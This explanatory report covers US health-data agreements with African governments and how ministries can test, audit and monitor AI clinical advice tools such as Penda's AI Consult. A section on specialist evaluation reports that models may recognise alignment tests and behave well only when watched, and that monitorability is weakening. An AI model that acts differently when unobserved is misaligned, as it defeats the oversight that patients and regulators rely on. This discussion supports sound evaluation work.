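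Uganda agreed on 10 December 2025 to a deal worth up to $1.7 billion over five years. ProPublica reviewed Uganda's data-sharing agreement, which gives American officials and their contractors direct, real-time access to nine health data systems for seven years. These include the central repository, laboratory data, data from community health workers, and the system that manages individual patients' electronic records. Uganda is to share only aggregated data without identifiers, for delivering and auditing health care. But it may share sensitive personal data if the people concerned consent, there is an international health emergency, and no other route would be timely and accurate.

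These terms are hard to reconcile, because somebody who needs only monthly totals does not need a login to a medical records system. An American auditor can open an individual file only if their account permits it. Uganda's technicians could create accounts that show only totals, and could review the log of what each account has opened. Nobody seems to have reported whether they have done either.

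The State Department told ProPublica that the agreements cover "the same kinds of aggregated, de-identified data" that countries have shared for years to fight HIV and malaria. It said it receives no personally identifiable information, that all sharing complies with each country's laws, and that it needs the data to improve health care and keep Americans safe. The department's criticism of the old arrangement is fair, because PEPFAR kept its own databases separate from governments' records, which was inefficient and, as the 2025 freeze showed, fragile.

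Stephanie Psaki, who coordinated global health security under President Biden, called the new approach a "blunt instrument" and said the United States would never accept the same terms in reverse. Abdoul Jalil Djiberou Mahamadou, a bioethics researcher, pointed out that Liberia's main agreement does not limit the data to the minimum needed, as American contracts normally do. Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer, doubted that Uganda could control the data after it left the country. He also asked whether the United States might refuse someone a visa because of their medical history.

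Separate agreements on disease samples worry critics even more. Zimba (2026), in *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*, reports that the United States may pass samples and related data to up to ten American organisations, which the agreements do not name. The country that supplied the samples would receive any resulting treatment only after American domestic need was met, and would have to pay for it.

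There is no documented case so far of anyone misusing data obtained under the agreements, so the critics' strongest point is about what the agreements leave open. ProPublica's experts had seen only some of the texts. The State Department has told ProPublica that it plans to release the documents in September 2027, when the first agreements will be well into their second year.

Kenya signed first, on 4 December 2025. It agreed to give access to seven years of health records in return for $1.6 billion over five years. Senator Okiya Omtatah and the Consumer Federation of Kenya challenged the agreement in court, and the High Court suspended it later that month. ProPublica reports that a court temporarily let it go ahead in May 2026. In October the Court of Appeal set aside the High Court's December orders. According to allAfrica, the judges decided that the risk to patients who depended on the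 programme for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment outweighed the risk of letting it proceed before a final ruling.

Justice Patricia Nyaundi issued that ruling on 8 December 2026, declaring both the health agreement and the data-sharing agreement unconstitutional. She refused to give the government the 30 days it wanted for diplomatic and legislative consultations, as ABC News' *A Kenyan court nullifies a $2.5bn 'America First' health deal* (2026) reports.

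Early accounts of the judge's reasons differ. KELIN and Xinhua's *Kenyan court nullifies U.S. health funding deal* (2026) report that the way the government made the agreements breached Article 10 of the constitution, which requires public participation. The New Statesman reports that she also found a failure to protect patients' privacy, and rejected the government's argument that anonymised data could not identify anyone. The government could hold public hearings and sign the same terms again if only the process was at fault, but it would have to change the terms if they were at fault too. An appeal could overturn either finding.

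Zambia rejected the first version of the health agreement that the United States offered it. On 6 October 2026, its health minister, Roma Chilengi, announced a revised agreement with no clauses on specimens and with those on individual health data "completely removed". It was due to be signed two days later. He had said the day before that the United States would provide $1.5 billion over five years. Zimbabwe rejected its agreement in February, partly over data and specimens, and in September the United States announced that it had ended all health assistance there. That month it also announced that it would phase out HIV funding in Namibia, which had reportedly rejected some of the same clauses, though neither government publicly linked the funding decision to the rejection.

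### How much leverage does a ministry have?

The data clauses were evidently negotiable, but a country that refused them could lose all its American health aid. It is unclear why Zambia did so much better than Zimbabwe. American negotiators had also asked Zambia for critical minerals, which may have given Zambia something else to bargain with, and relations between the United States and Zimbabwe were already poor.

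Publicity seems to have helped some countries get better terms. An analysis by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which ProPublica reviewed, found that some obtained shorter durations and extra protections after the outcry in Kenya. Kenya had signed before anyone could compare terms. A ministry dealing with an AI lab today is in much the same position because none of the African programmes has published its data terms. Ministries could compare terms with little effort by showing one another their drafts, if the labs' confidentiality clauses allow it.

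A ministry risks less by refusing a lab than by refusing the United States. Zimbabwe lost money that paid for existing care, whereas a ministry that turns down AI credits loses a tool most of its clinics have never had. The labs also compete with one another, and some want an African government as a showcase. Their standard terms are clearer about training on data than the American agreements seem to be about commercial use. A ministry should settle the data terms, like the price, before the pilot.

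In other ways, a lab is harder to supervise than the State Department. The department says it wants only aggregate data, but a model cannot check a treatment plan without the patient's details. The Consumer Federation of Kenya argued that Kenyan courts and regulators could not recall or restrict data after it had gone to the United States, and much the same is true of data on a lab's servers there. A customer can sue a company for breach of contract, up to whatever liability cap it has accepted, but the ministry may not be the customer, because the integrator signs the contract that governs the data, while the ministry signs a memorandum.

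Kenya's ruling could also affect the labs. Justice Nyaundi held that the agreement was not a treaty, but that the government still could not commit Kenyans to it without meaningful public participation. Article 10 binds officials whenever they make or carry out public policy, so a campaigner could try the same argument against an agreement with a lab, even one that is not legally binding. Kenya is among the countries where Horizon1000 plans to expand next. Its health ministry would be wise to publish the data terms and hold hearings before any clinic sends consultation data abroad.

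## Can a ministry audit a model it cannot inspect?

A ministry technician can find out which patient details a clinic tool sends to a lab, but it is harder to find out whether the advice that comes back is safe. Even with a copy of the model, nobody could tell from its parameters what advice it would give for a child with a fever. A ministry therefore has to audit the model from outside, and some questions are easier to answer that way than others.

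To check whether the tool gives safe advice to the country's patients, in the languages their nurses use, a ministry only needs to send it cases and read the replies. It can do this through the API or, better, through a test copy of the software that clinics will use. To check whether the lab and the integrator do what they promised, such as running the model version they named, the ministry needs logs, contracts and the integrator's instructions. It can ask for these before it agrees to anything.

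The model might also behave harmfully in ways that ordinary tests miss. Evaluators who investigate this want to see the model's unedited reasoning, versions the lab has not released, and records of how the lab trains and monitors its models. Some also want to study the parameters directly. No lab appears to have given a health ministry this kind of access.

### A test built from local cases

Before testing the advice, the ministry has to fix the exact model version, the integrator's instructions and the settings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health developed its clinic tool, AI Consult. Early versions showed too many red alerts about gaps in a patient's history, so Penda loosened the threshold by rewording the instructions. The same model can therefore give a nurse a warning under one set of instructions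 and none under another.

Penda has made this part of an audit unusually easy. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the 2026 report of the randomised trial in Penda's clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues point readers to the tool's full instructions. They add that Penda and its software supplier will set up a working test copy for outsiders for $700, plus up to $500 a month. Any ministry could ask an integrator for the same.

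Next, the ministry should draw test cases at random from real consultations, remove names, and leave in the shorthand and spelling mistakes. Rwanda already has something close to this. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues had 101 community health workers in four districts record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Of the 7,143 questions, nurses rejected 1,534 because they lacked information, did not follow the set format or were hard to hear. Those exclusions are reasonable when comparing models, but a safety test should keep incomplete questions because nurses in a busy clinic will send them too. If a question omits a child's weight, the model's reply may contain a guessed dose instead of a request for the weight.

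The lab should not see the cases in advance. Rutunda and colleagues published 524 of their questions with the graded answers, so future models may train on them. They donated the full set of 5,609 to the Rwanda Biomedical Centre, which carries out the health ministry's programmes. That leaves it with about 5,000 unpublished questions for testing new models. (The labs' computers processed nearly all of them during the study, so their secrecy depends partly on the labs' promise not to train on API data.)

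Clinicians then write a reference answer to each case from the national guidelines, before anyone sees the model's reply. They also need a written definition of "dangerous", which might include recommending an overdose or a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy, or failing to refer a child who has had convulsions. The ministry can draw on PATH's *Designing Trust* (2025), which includes a playbook for evaluating medical models.

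Two other clinicians grade every reply separately, without knowing whether it came from the model or from a colleague. Hiding the source completely is hard because length and layout can give it away. Rutunda and colleagues also thought that their evaluators favoured the models' longer, more structured answers. It helps if the human replies follow the tool's format. The ministry should also include some replies with known dangerous errors to measure how many the graders catch.

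Graders will sometimes disagree. In Rwanda, the researchers dropped 18 questions on which the evaluators' scores stayed too far apart, while in the Kenyan trial a third physician settled disagreements. The Kenyan rule suits a safety test better, because dropping disputed cases may remove the borderline cases that matter most. Graders should also see the cases in which the tool showed no warning, because some of those patients may have needed a referral that the tool missed.

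### How many cases are enough?

To be 95% confident that dangerous advice occurs in fewer than 1 case in 1,000, the ministry would need to test the tool on about 3,000 random cases and see no dangerous replies. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no dangerous reply in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 cases when *p* is 0.001. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases with no dangerous reply, the ministry can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

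At five minutes a case, one clinician would need 250 hours to grade 3,000 cases, or a little over six working weeks. Having two clinicians grade every case would bring the total to 500 hours. Rutunda and colleagues paid senior doctors about $9.17 for each answer they evaluated, and at that rate the double grading would cost about $55,000. The models' replies in Kinyarwanda cost less than half a US cent each, or about $13 for all 3,000.

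A tool that gives dangerous advice once in 2,000 cases is twice as safe as the standard requires, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. The ministry could allow for one failure by planning about 4,750 cases instead, but it should decide this before testing starts so that it doesn't change the rule to excuse a failure.

A ministry can save a lot of time by grading 300 of the 3,000 cases first. If the true rate of dangerous replies is 1 in 100, those 300 have a 95% chance of containing at least one, and grading them takes the two clinicians only 50 hours. If they find one, the ministry can send the tool back to the integrator and grade the remaining 2,700 only when a version passes the first stage. A repaired version needs fresh cases, since the integrator may have fixed only the ones it saw.

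Each further language needs its own sample, so three languages would take 1,500 hours of grading. A random sample may also include too few cases of a particular condition. About 20% of the Rwandan questions concerned malaria, so a random 3,000 would include roughly 600 of them, and finding no failures among those would put the failure rate for malaria below 0.5%. Only 72 of the 5,609 questions concerned gender-based violence, so a random 3,000 would include about 39. Even if the model failed none of those, it could still give dangerous advice in 7% of such cases. The ministry should draw extra cases for rare but serious conditions and report them separately.

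These calculations assume that graders notice every dangerous reply. If they miss a third of the planted errors, the ministry needs 4,500 cases for the same confidence.

For now, AI graders are more useful for picking out suspicious replies for a clinician to read than for certifying that a tool is safe. *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compares five AI graders with six clinicians on answers to the Rwandan questions. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, and combining several models added one more. Some models graded too harshly and others too leniently, and performance was substantially worse in Kinyarwanda. In the 2025 Penda study, the tool reduced treatment errors by 22% according to grading by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but by 13% according to physicians. The tool was also built on an OpenAI model. Newer models may grade better, but a ministry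 would have to check them against its own clinicians before relying on them.

### What the Kenyan studies found

AI Consult is probably the most closely studied tool of its kind in Africa, and its history shows how much audit results depend on who does the grading. Soon after Penda introduced the first version in February 2024, its quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases. The team rated 85 of the replies good or outstanding and 14 neutral, and found none unsafe. The remaining case had too few notes to judge.

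But Penda's 99 clean cases cannot rule out a harm rate of 3%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, in which an outside panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from later that year, reported actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8%. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but more likely Penda's own team and the outside panel judged harm differently. The panel also found 118 encounters in which the tool's advice led the clinician to remove a risk from their original notes. A ministry shown only Penda's audit would have had a much more favorable picture of the tool's safety.

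The larger 2025 study used a redesigned version of the tool that checks every visit in the background. According to Korom and colleagues, clinicians with the tool avoided one treatment error for every 14 visits. Because treatment errors fell by 13%, this implies that the raters found them in about 55% of visits without the tool. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, warns that such high baseline error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the improvement. When researchers phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

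The randomised trial is stronger evidence. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda facilities. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis.

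Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and facilities, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. Neither result is conclusive, and the adjusted one is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, which was optimistic because clinicians could ignore the tool.

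Six Kenyan family physicians also examined 1,000 replies that had triggered red alerts. They rated 92% as at least mostly safe and appropriate, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as clearly so. Because the sample included only red alerts, it can't show how often the tool failed to raise one when it should have. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases, and the physicians considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in just 28%. Most of the missed benefit may therefore be due to how people use the tool.

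Nobody found a serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients died or went to hospital in the group with the tool, and 17 in the group without it. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. A ministry can find rare dangerous advice much more cheaply with its 3,000 written cases, but it can't learn from them how often a nurse would act on that advice.

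Both studies used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the trial used the May 2025 release. OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and they may be right, but neither study tested a model that a ministry is likely to choose today.

The trial was more independent of OpenAI than the 2025 study was. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda, although outside physicians rated the visits. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, PATH sponsored it, and researchers at a Kenyan institute led it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis, and Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before the offer. Two of the trial's researchers held stock options in Penda. The trial missed its main target and its researchers said so plainly, which is some reassurance. But the Gates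 Foundation also co-sponsors Horizon1000, so the trial was independent of OpenAI but not of the people promoting these tools.

### Kinyarwanda and other African languages

The same Gates Foundation grant funded the Rwandan study and the Kenyan trial, and Bilal Mateen of PATH was a senior researcher on both. These ties don't make either study wrong, but a ministry should know about them before treating the two as independent confirmation.

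Rutunda and colleagues compared five models with Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses. Evaluators scored each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including possible harm, missing information and understanding of local conditions. In English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. OpenAI's o3-mini scored slightly lower, followed by two open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 at 4.16 and the medical model Meditron-70B at 3.99. All five scored higher than the clinicians, and Gemini averaged 0.83 points more than the general practitioners.

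This result is impressive, but part of the gap may reflect writing style. The clinicians fell behind mostly by leaving out important information. They were paid to answer typed or dictated questions, and they answered briefly, as a busy doctor would.

In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's answers were unusable, and the other four models lost an average of 0.15 points. A small drop in the average doesn't show that a model is safe, because one lethal answer among a hundred good ones lowers the mean by less than 0.04. The Kinyarwanda comparison also rests on only 105 questions, so even if none of the answers had been dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could have been nearly 3%.

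Google has since moved on to Gemini 4. Rwanda could use the unpublished questions and a few weeks of doctors' time to test how that model, or any other, performs in Kinyarwanda. Few ministries have such a set of questions. Rwanda's was fairly cheap to produce, with nurses paid about $0.48 to check each question and linguists $1.13 to review it.

Other benchmarks cover more languages in less local detail. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) describes tests of 56 models on medical questions in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, but not Kinyarwanda. *AfriMed-QA* (Asiedu, 2025) presents sets of African health questions that Google Research developed with partners across the continent. The main set is in English, and models performed differently on it than on questions from American medical exams. Google sells one of the leading models, but a lab can't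 easily favor its own model in a public question set that its rivals can also use.

A ministry could use these results to shortlist models. A model that does badly on Swahili exam questions is unlikely to do well with a Tanzanian nurse's notes, but a good score doesn't establish that it will. Some studies test people using a model instead of the model alone. Moosa, Malumi and colleagues (2025) had 36 Nigerian health workers answer patients' questions with and without ChatGPT, and clinicians and patients preferred the assisted answers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a prospective study in Rwanda of model support for community health workers in the field, which is closer to what a ministry needs to know than any exam.

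### Checking the supplier's promises

A test result applies only to the setup tested. To confirm that clinics are using the same setup, the ministry needs logs showing the model version, the integrator's instructions and the settings behind each reply. An auditor can pick 50 clinic visits at random, ask the integrator for those records, and send the same inputs through the test copy. The replies won't match word for word, because a model's answers vary, but the auditor will see any different version name or changed instruction in the records.

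Such checks catch honest mistakes as well as broken promises. During the Kenyan trial, a wrong setting in the medical records software gave AI Consult to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it. The researchers were looking for this kind of error and could see who had used the tool, so they found the 45 affected visits and corrected the setting. A ministry without logs would have no way to notice such an error.

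This kind of audit requires a software developer and a signed agreement giving the ministry the right to see the records, but no special knowledge of how models work. The agreement is harder to get. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult fell outside its remit. A regulator that takes this view is unlikely to demand the supplier's documents, so the ministry has to get them through its own agreement.

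### What specialists can say about the model itself

AI safety researchers worry most about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might behave well in tests but differently elsewhere. For a tool that shows a nurse two sentences of advice, misalignment is a much more remote danger than a wrong dose. It is more serious for the government developers in Rwanda who are getting Claude Code, because that tool can write and run programs.

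Local cases provide little evidence about this, so a ministry has to rely on organisations with better access. One is METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its access included unreleased models and their raw reasoning.

Even specialists reach limited conclusions about a model's risks. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.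 They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than a ministry official, or any other outsider, would have concluded from the public report.

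METR had much more access for two assessments it published in November, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. A ministry relying on an evaluator's opinion about hidden behaviour would be in the same position as those readers.

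Even with better access, a ministry may not be able to tell whether a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). If that suspicion causes a model to behave well, the test result is weak evidence of what it does in ordinary use. The figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently as a result, and it comes from tests of alignment, not medical questions. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own report that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues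 (2026) add that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A ministry has a small advantage over the specialists here because it can test a model with cases from real consultations, sent through the clinic's own software. These cases look almost exactly like ordinary use, so they give the model fewer clues that someone is testing it than an invented scenario would.

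A ministry can also ask the lab whether an outside evaluator has examined this version of the model, what the evaluator could see, and whether the lab could block or edit the findings. From the answers, the ministry can judge how much to trust an assurance about the model, but not whether the model is safe. Evaluators such as METR and AISI concentrate on catastrophic risks, so a ministry can't expect them to check malaria advice. A testing centre shared by several countries might do so.

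### Are medicines any different?

A sceptic might say that requiring a ministry to understand a model asks too much of AI. Regulators approve medicines because trials show that they help more than they harm, even when nobody fully understands how they work. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not explain how it relieves pain until 1971.

This reply is a good one for the safety of clinical advice. Counting dangerous answers or treatment failures doesn't require interpreting GPT-4o's parameters, and the Kenyan trial is much the same kind of evidence that a drug regulator would want. Misalignment specialists also use outcomes as evidence. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks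 without major incidents.

If AI Consult is judged as a medicine, however, it has not yet been shown to prevent treatment failure. A ministry could still reasonably adopt it, because the model cost only four US cents a patient, clinicians kept better notes, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents a patient. But the ministry shouldn't tell patients that a trial has shown they will recover more often.

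The comparison is weaker in other respects. A regulator that doesn't know how a drug works still knows exactly what is in the tablet, and next year's tablets will contain the same thing. A lab can change a model after the ministry has approved it. A drug also has a limited set of approved uses, so researchers know what to measure. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear what the main measure should be for a tool that advises on everything from coughs to diabetes.

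Unlike a drug, an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested. This matters little for the wrong doses and missed referrals that a local test looks for, because these are mostly ordinary mistakes. It matters more for deliberate misbehaviour, where a long record of good outcomes is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way when unobserved and in new situations.

Medicines also have a regulator that can inspect the factory, demand the trial data and take a drug off the market. Kenya's regulator declined that role for AI Consult. A ministry that wants to judge a frontier model by its outcomes, as it would a medicine, needs someone with those powers, which could come from a change in the law or from terms it negotiates with the supplier.

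## Can a ministry monitor the model once clinics use it?

OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o, the model used in both Kenyan studies of AI Consult, on 14 January 2027. It notified customers on 14 October 2026 and recommends switching to GPT-6 Luna, which neither study tested. A ministry that had approved a clinic tool based on those studies would have three months to find out whether the evidence still applied.

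A tool can also get worse even if the lab changes nothing. The integrator may edit its instructions to the model, clinicians may come to trust the tool too much, or clinics may start to see different patients.

### How long a model version lasts

Anthropic publishes its terms for retiring models in *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI and Google have similar pages. If the integrator buys the model through a cloud company, that company's retirement dates usually apply instead. Microsoft and Google Cloud publish theirs, and Amazon lists its dates in AWS's *Model lifecycle*.

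| Where the tool gets its model | Notice before retirement | What happens on the date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Google (Gemini API) | In 2026, from no earlier warning in the changelog to more than 3 months | Requests fail or go to a newer model |
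| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Standard service moves to a newer model unless the customer turns this off |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail |

These notice periods are not guaranteed. OpenAI's policy seems to call for six months' notice for a generally available model like GPT-4o, but customers got three. The policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, and OpenAI doesn't say on its page whether either applied. A developer complained on the OpenAI community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". A ministry that needs six months' notice should get it written into a contract.

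Google redirects requests for an older model to a newer one, so the tool keeps running and the change is harder to notice than a failed request. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October. A clinic tool built on 3.7 Flash would have changed models after eight weeks, and the nurse's screen would have looked the same. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and Google plans to redirect requests for it from 15 December. Google announced this on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's notices.

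The labs also email warnings of a model's retirement to the account holder, usually the integrator, so the ministry learns of it only if the integrator forwards the email.

An integrator can keep using one version of a model by requesting it by its full name, but the supplier usually retires that version after one to two years. Anthropic says it will keep its newest models available for at least a year after release, and it retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about 14 months. Microsoft does not extend its 18-month limit for anyone. Some suppliers also offer a general name that always leads to their latest model. Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a different model in January 2026 and again in May, so an integrator that used that name had accepted both changes in advance.

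Keeping a model version for longer requires a special agreement. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after it shuts a version down, and Amazon allows for private arrangements between a customer and a lab. Neither company gives a price. Without such an agreement, a ministry should expect to retest its clinic tool about once a year.

### What changes inside the clinic

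Penda designed AI Consult so that its engineers could easily switch to another model. That protects Penda if OpenAI raises its prices, but it also lets an integrator change the model behind a clinic tool in an afternoon.

Small edits to the surrounding software matter too. While testing the tool, Korom and colleagues found that acknowledging a red alert made the software check the notes again, which could trap clinicians in a cycle of inappropriate pop-ups. Penda fixed this, but a later edit could introduce a similar fault, and clinicians who get too many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

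A better model can still make a tool worse if it is slower. Penda found that clinicians were uncomfortable changing the next steps once they had explained them to a patient, so a late warning did little good. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed. Google warns that the model replacing Gemini 4 Argon may take longer on complex tasks. An exam-style test would give the slower model a higher score without revealing the problem.

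Clinicians' behaviour is harder to track. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations the outside panel found in Kenyan records (58%) appeared in the clinicians' final notes, although in most encounters clinicians changed nothing in their notes. Some clinicians may have had the same bad idea before the tool suggested it, but the researchers were still worried by what they called an "asymmetric adoption" of harmful and beneficial advice.

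This tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily is called automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians read case descriptions alongside AI recommendations. Systematically biased recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. A ministry shouldn't assume that the written reason AI Consult gives with each alert is enough protection.

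Clinicians relying too little on the tool is also a problem. In the randomised trial, clinicians rejected the advice behind 23% of the red alerts that physicians reviewed, though the physicians thought most of the advice was sound. A ministry therefore can't judge a tool by how often clinicians follow its advice, because a rise from 20% to 60% would be good or bad depending on whether the advice was right.

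Over several years, clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise. Agweyu and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a Polish study of doctors who check the bowel for growths. After AI assistance became routine in their clinics, the doctors found at least one growth in 22% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28% before. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

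AI Consult checks what the clinician has already written, so if the software saves those first notes, reviewers can see whether clinicians' unaided plans improve or get worse. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the 2025 study, which Korom and colleagues take as a sign that clinicians were learning. But a higher threshold for red alerts or a model that missed more errors would produce the same fall, so the ministry also needs to know which version was running.

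A tool's error rate can also change because its patients change. The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347 patients, all from private urban clinics, and only 136 of them (1.5%) were over 55. Suppose a tool makes a serious error in 1% of adults' visits and 5% of infants' visits. If the ministry extends it to rural child health clinics and infants go from a tenth of patients to three tenths, the overall error rate rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, even though the tool performs as well as before in each age group. Reporting results by age group would make this visible.

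### A monitoring system for the nurse's tool

To monitor the model, the ministry first needs a log of each consultation. The log should hold the nurse's entry before any advice, the model's reply, whether the tool showed that reply, and the final notes. It should also hold the version of the integrator's instructions and the model name that the lab returned, which may differ from the one the integrator requested. The integrator can copy the log to a ministry computer every night, with names removed. If the lab has agreed to keep no data, this may be the only record.

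Software can then check for unannounced changes by sending the same 50 invented cases through the tool each morning and counting the warnings. This would cost less than $100 a year at the price Rutunda and colleagues paid for replies in Kinyarwanda. Some variation is normal, and Anthropic's newest models no longer accept the setting that developers used to make replies less random. But if the daily count falls to 11 after months at about 20, someone should phone the integrator.

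Every month, clinicians from outside the clinics review a random sample of real consultations. As in the original audit, the sample must include visits in which the tool gave no advice. Reviewers record whether the advice was dangerous, whether the clinician followed it, and whether the final plan contained a serious error. From these answers, the ministry can tell a bad model from a good one that clinicians ignore.

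If the tool recommends an overdose, shows one patient's details in another's record, or stops working across a district, the integrator should have to report it within a day rather than wait for the monthly sample. Nurses need an equally quick way to report problems, such as a button beside the advice.

This list should be short. The Kenyan trial recorded 33 hospital admissions and deaths among 9,691 patients, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. At the same rate, a million consultations would include about 3,400 such events, nearly all caused by illness. Asking for a report on every one would overwhelm the ministry's reviewers. It should instead ask for cases in which a clinician suspects the advice was at fault, and check deaths against the log separately.

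Before any change of model, the integrator should run the old and new versions on the same set of cases, and clinicians should grade both without knowing which is which. They should also time the replies. The ministry can reuse cases from its original audit if the integrator has never seen them. After the change, the old version should stay available for a few weeks in case it is needed again. On Amazon's service, customers may lose access to a model in its notice period if they don't use it for 15 days, so the daily test cases should also go to the old version.

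Finally, a named official needs the authority to switch the tool off and a way to do so without the integrator's help. The simplest way is a setting in the medical record software that stops it calling the tool. The official also needs written rules on when to switch the tool off, agreed before the first clinic starts. Otherwise the official will have to make the decision during an argument with a donor and justify it alone. Switching off a good tool also lets through errors it would have prevented, so the rules should allow the official to turn it off for one condition or one language and leave the rest running.

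### How many consultations must someone read?

Suppose clinicians who use the tool make serious errors in 2% of consultations, and after a model update the rate doubles to 4%. Chance alone makes the number of errors in a sample go up and down, so reviewers need enough consultations to tell a real rise from a bad month. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the rate really has doubled, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it. The standard formula gives the number of consultations needed on each side of the change:

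*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, *n* is about 1,140 consultations before the update and the same number after it. Reviewers would expect to find about 23 serious errors in the first group and 46 in the second.

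Monitoring for moderate changes is a job for a national team. A district medical officer who reviews 50 consultations a month would need almost two years to read 1,140, and by then the lab would probably have retired the model. A country with 30 districts, like Rwanda, could review 38 from each and reach 1,140 in a month. At five minutes each, that takes 95 hours, a little over half of one doctor's working month.

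A district can still detect a large rise in errors. If the error rate jumped from 2% to 10%, 135 consultations on each side of the comparison would be enough to show it, and the same officer could review them in under three months.

A national sample can also miss a problem confined to one district. If errors double in only one of 30 equal districts, perhaps because its nurses write in a different language, the national rate rises from 2% to about 2.07%. Detecting that rise would take roughly 700,000 consultations from before the change and as many from after it. The ministry should therefore take extra cases from places where it has reason to worry, such as a district that has just started using the tool or one that uses a language the model handles poorly.

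Frequent checking also produces false alarms. A ministry that makes a fresh comparison every month has roughly a one in four chance of seeing at least one apparent decline in a year when nothing has changed. One bad month is a reason to read more cases before switching off the tool.

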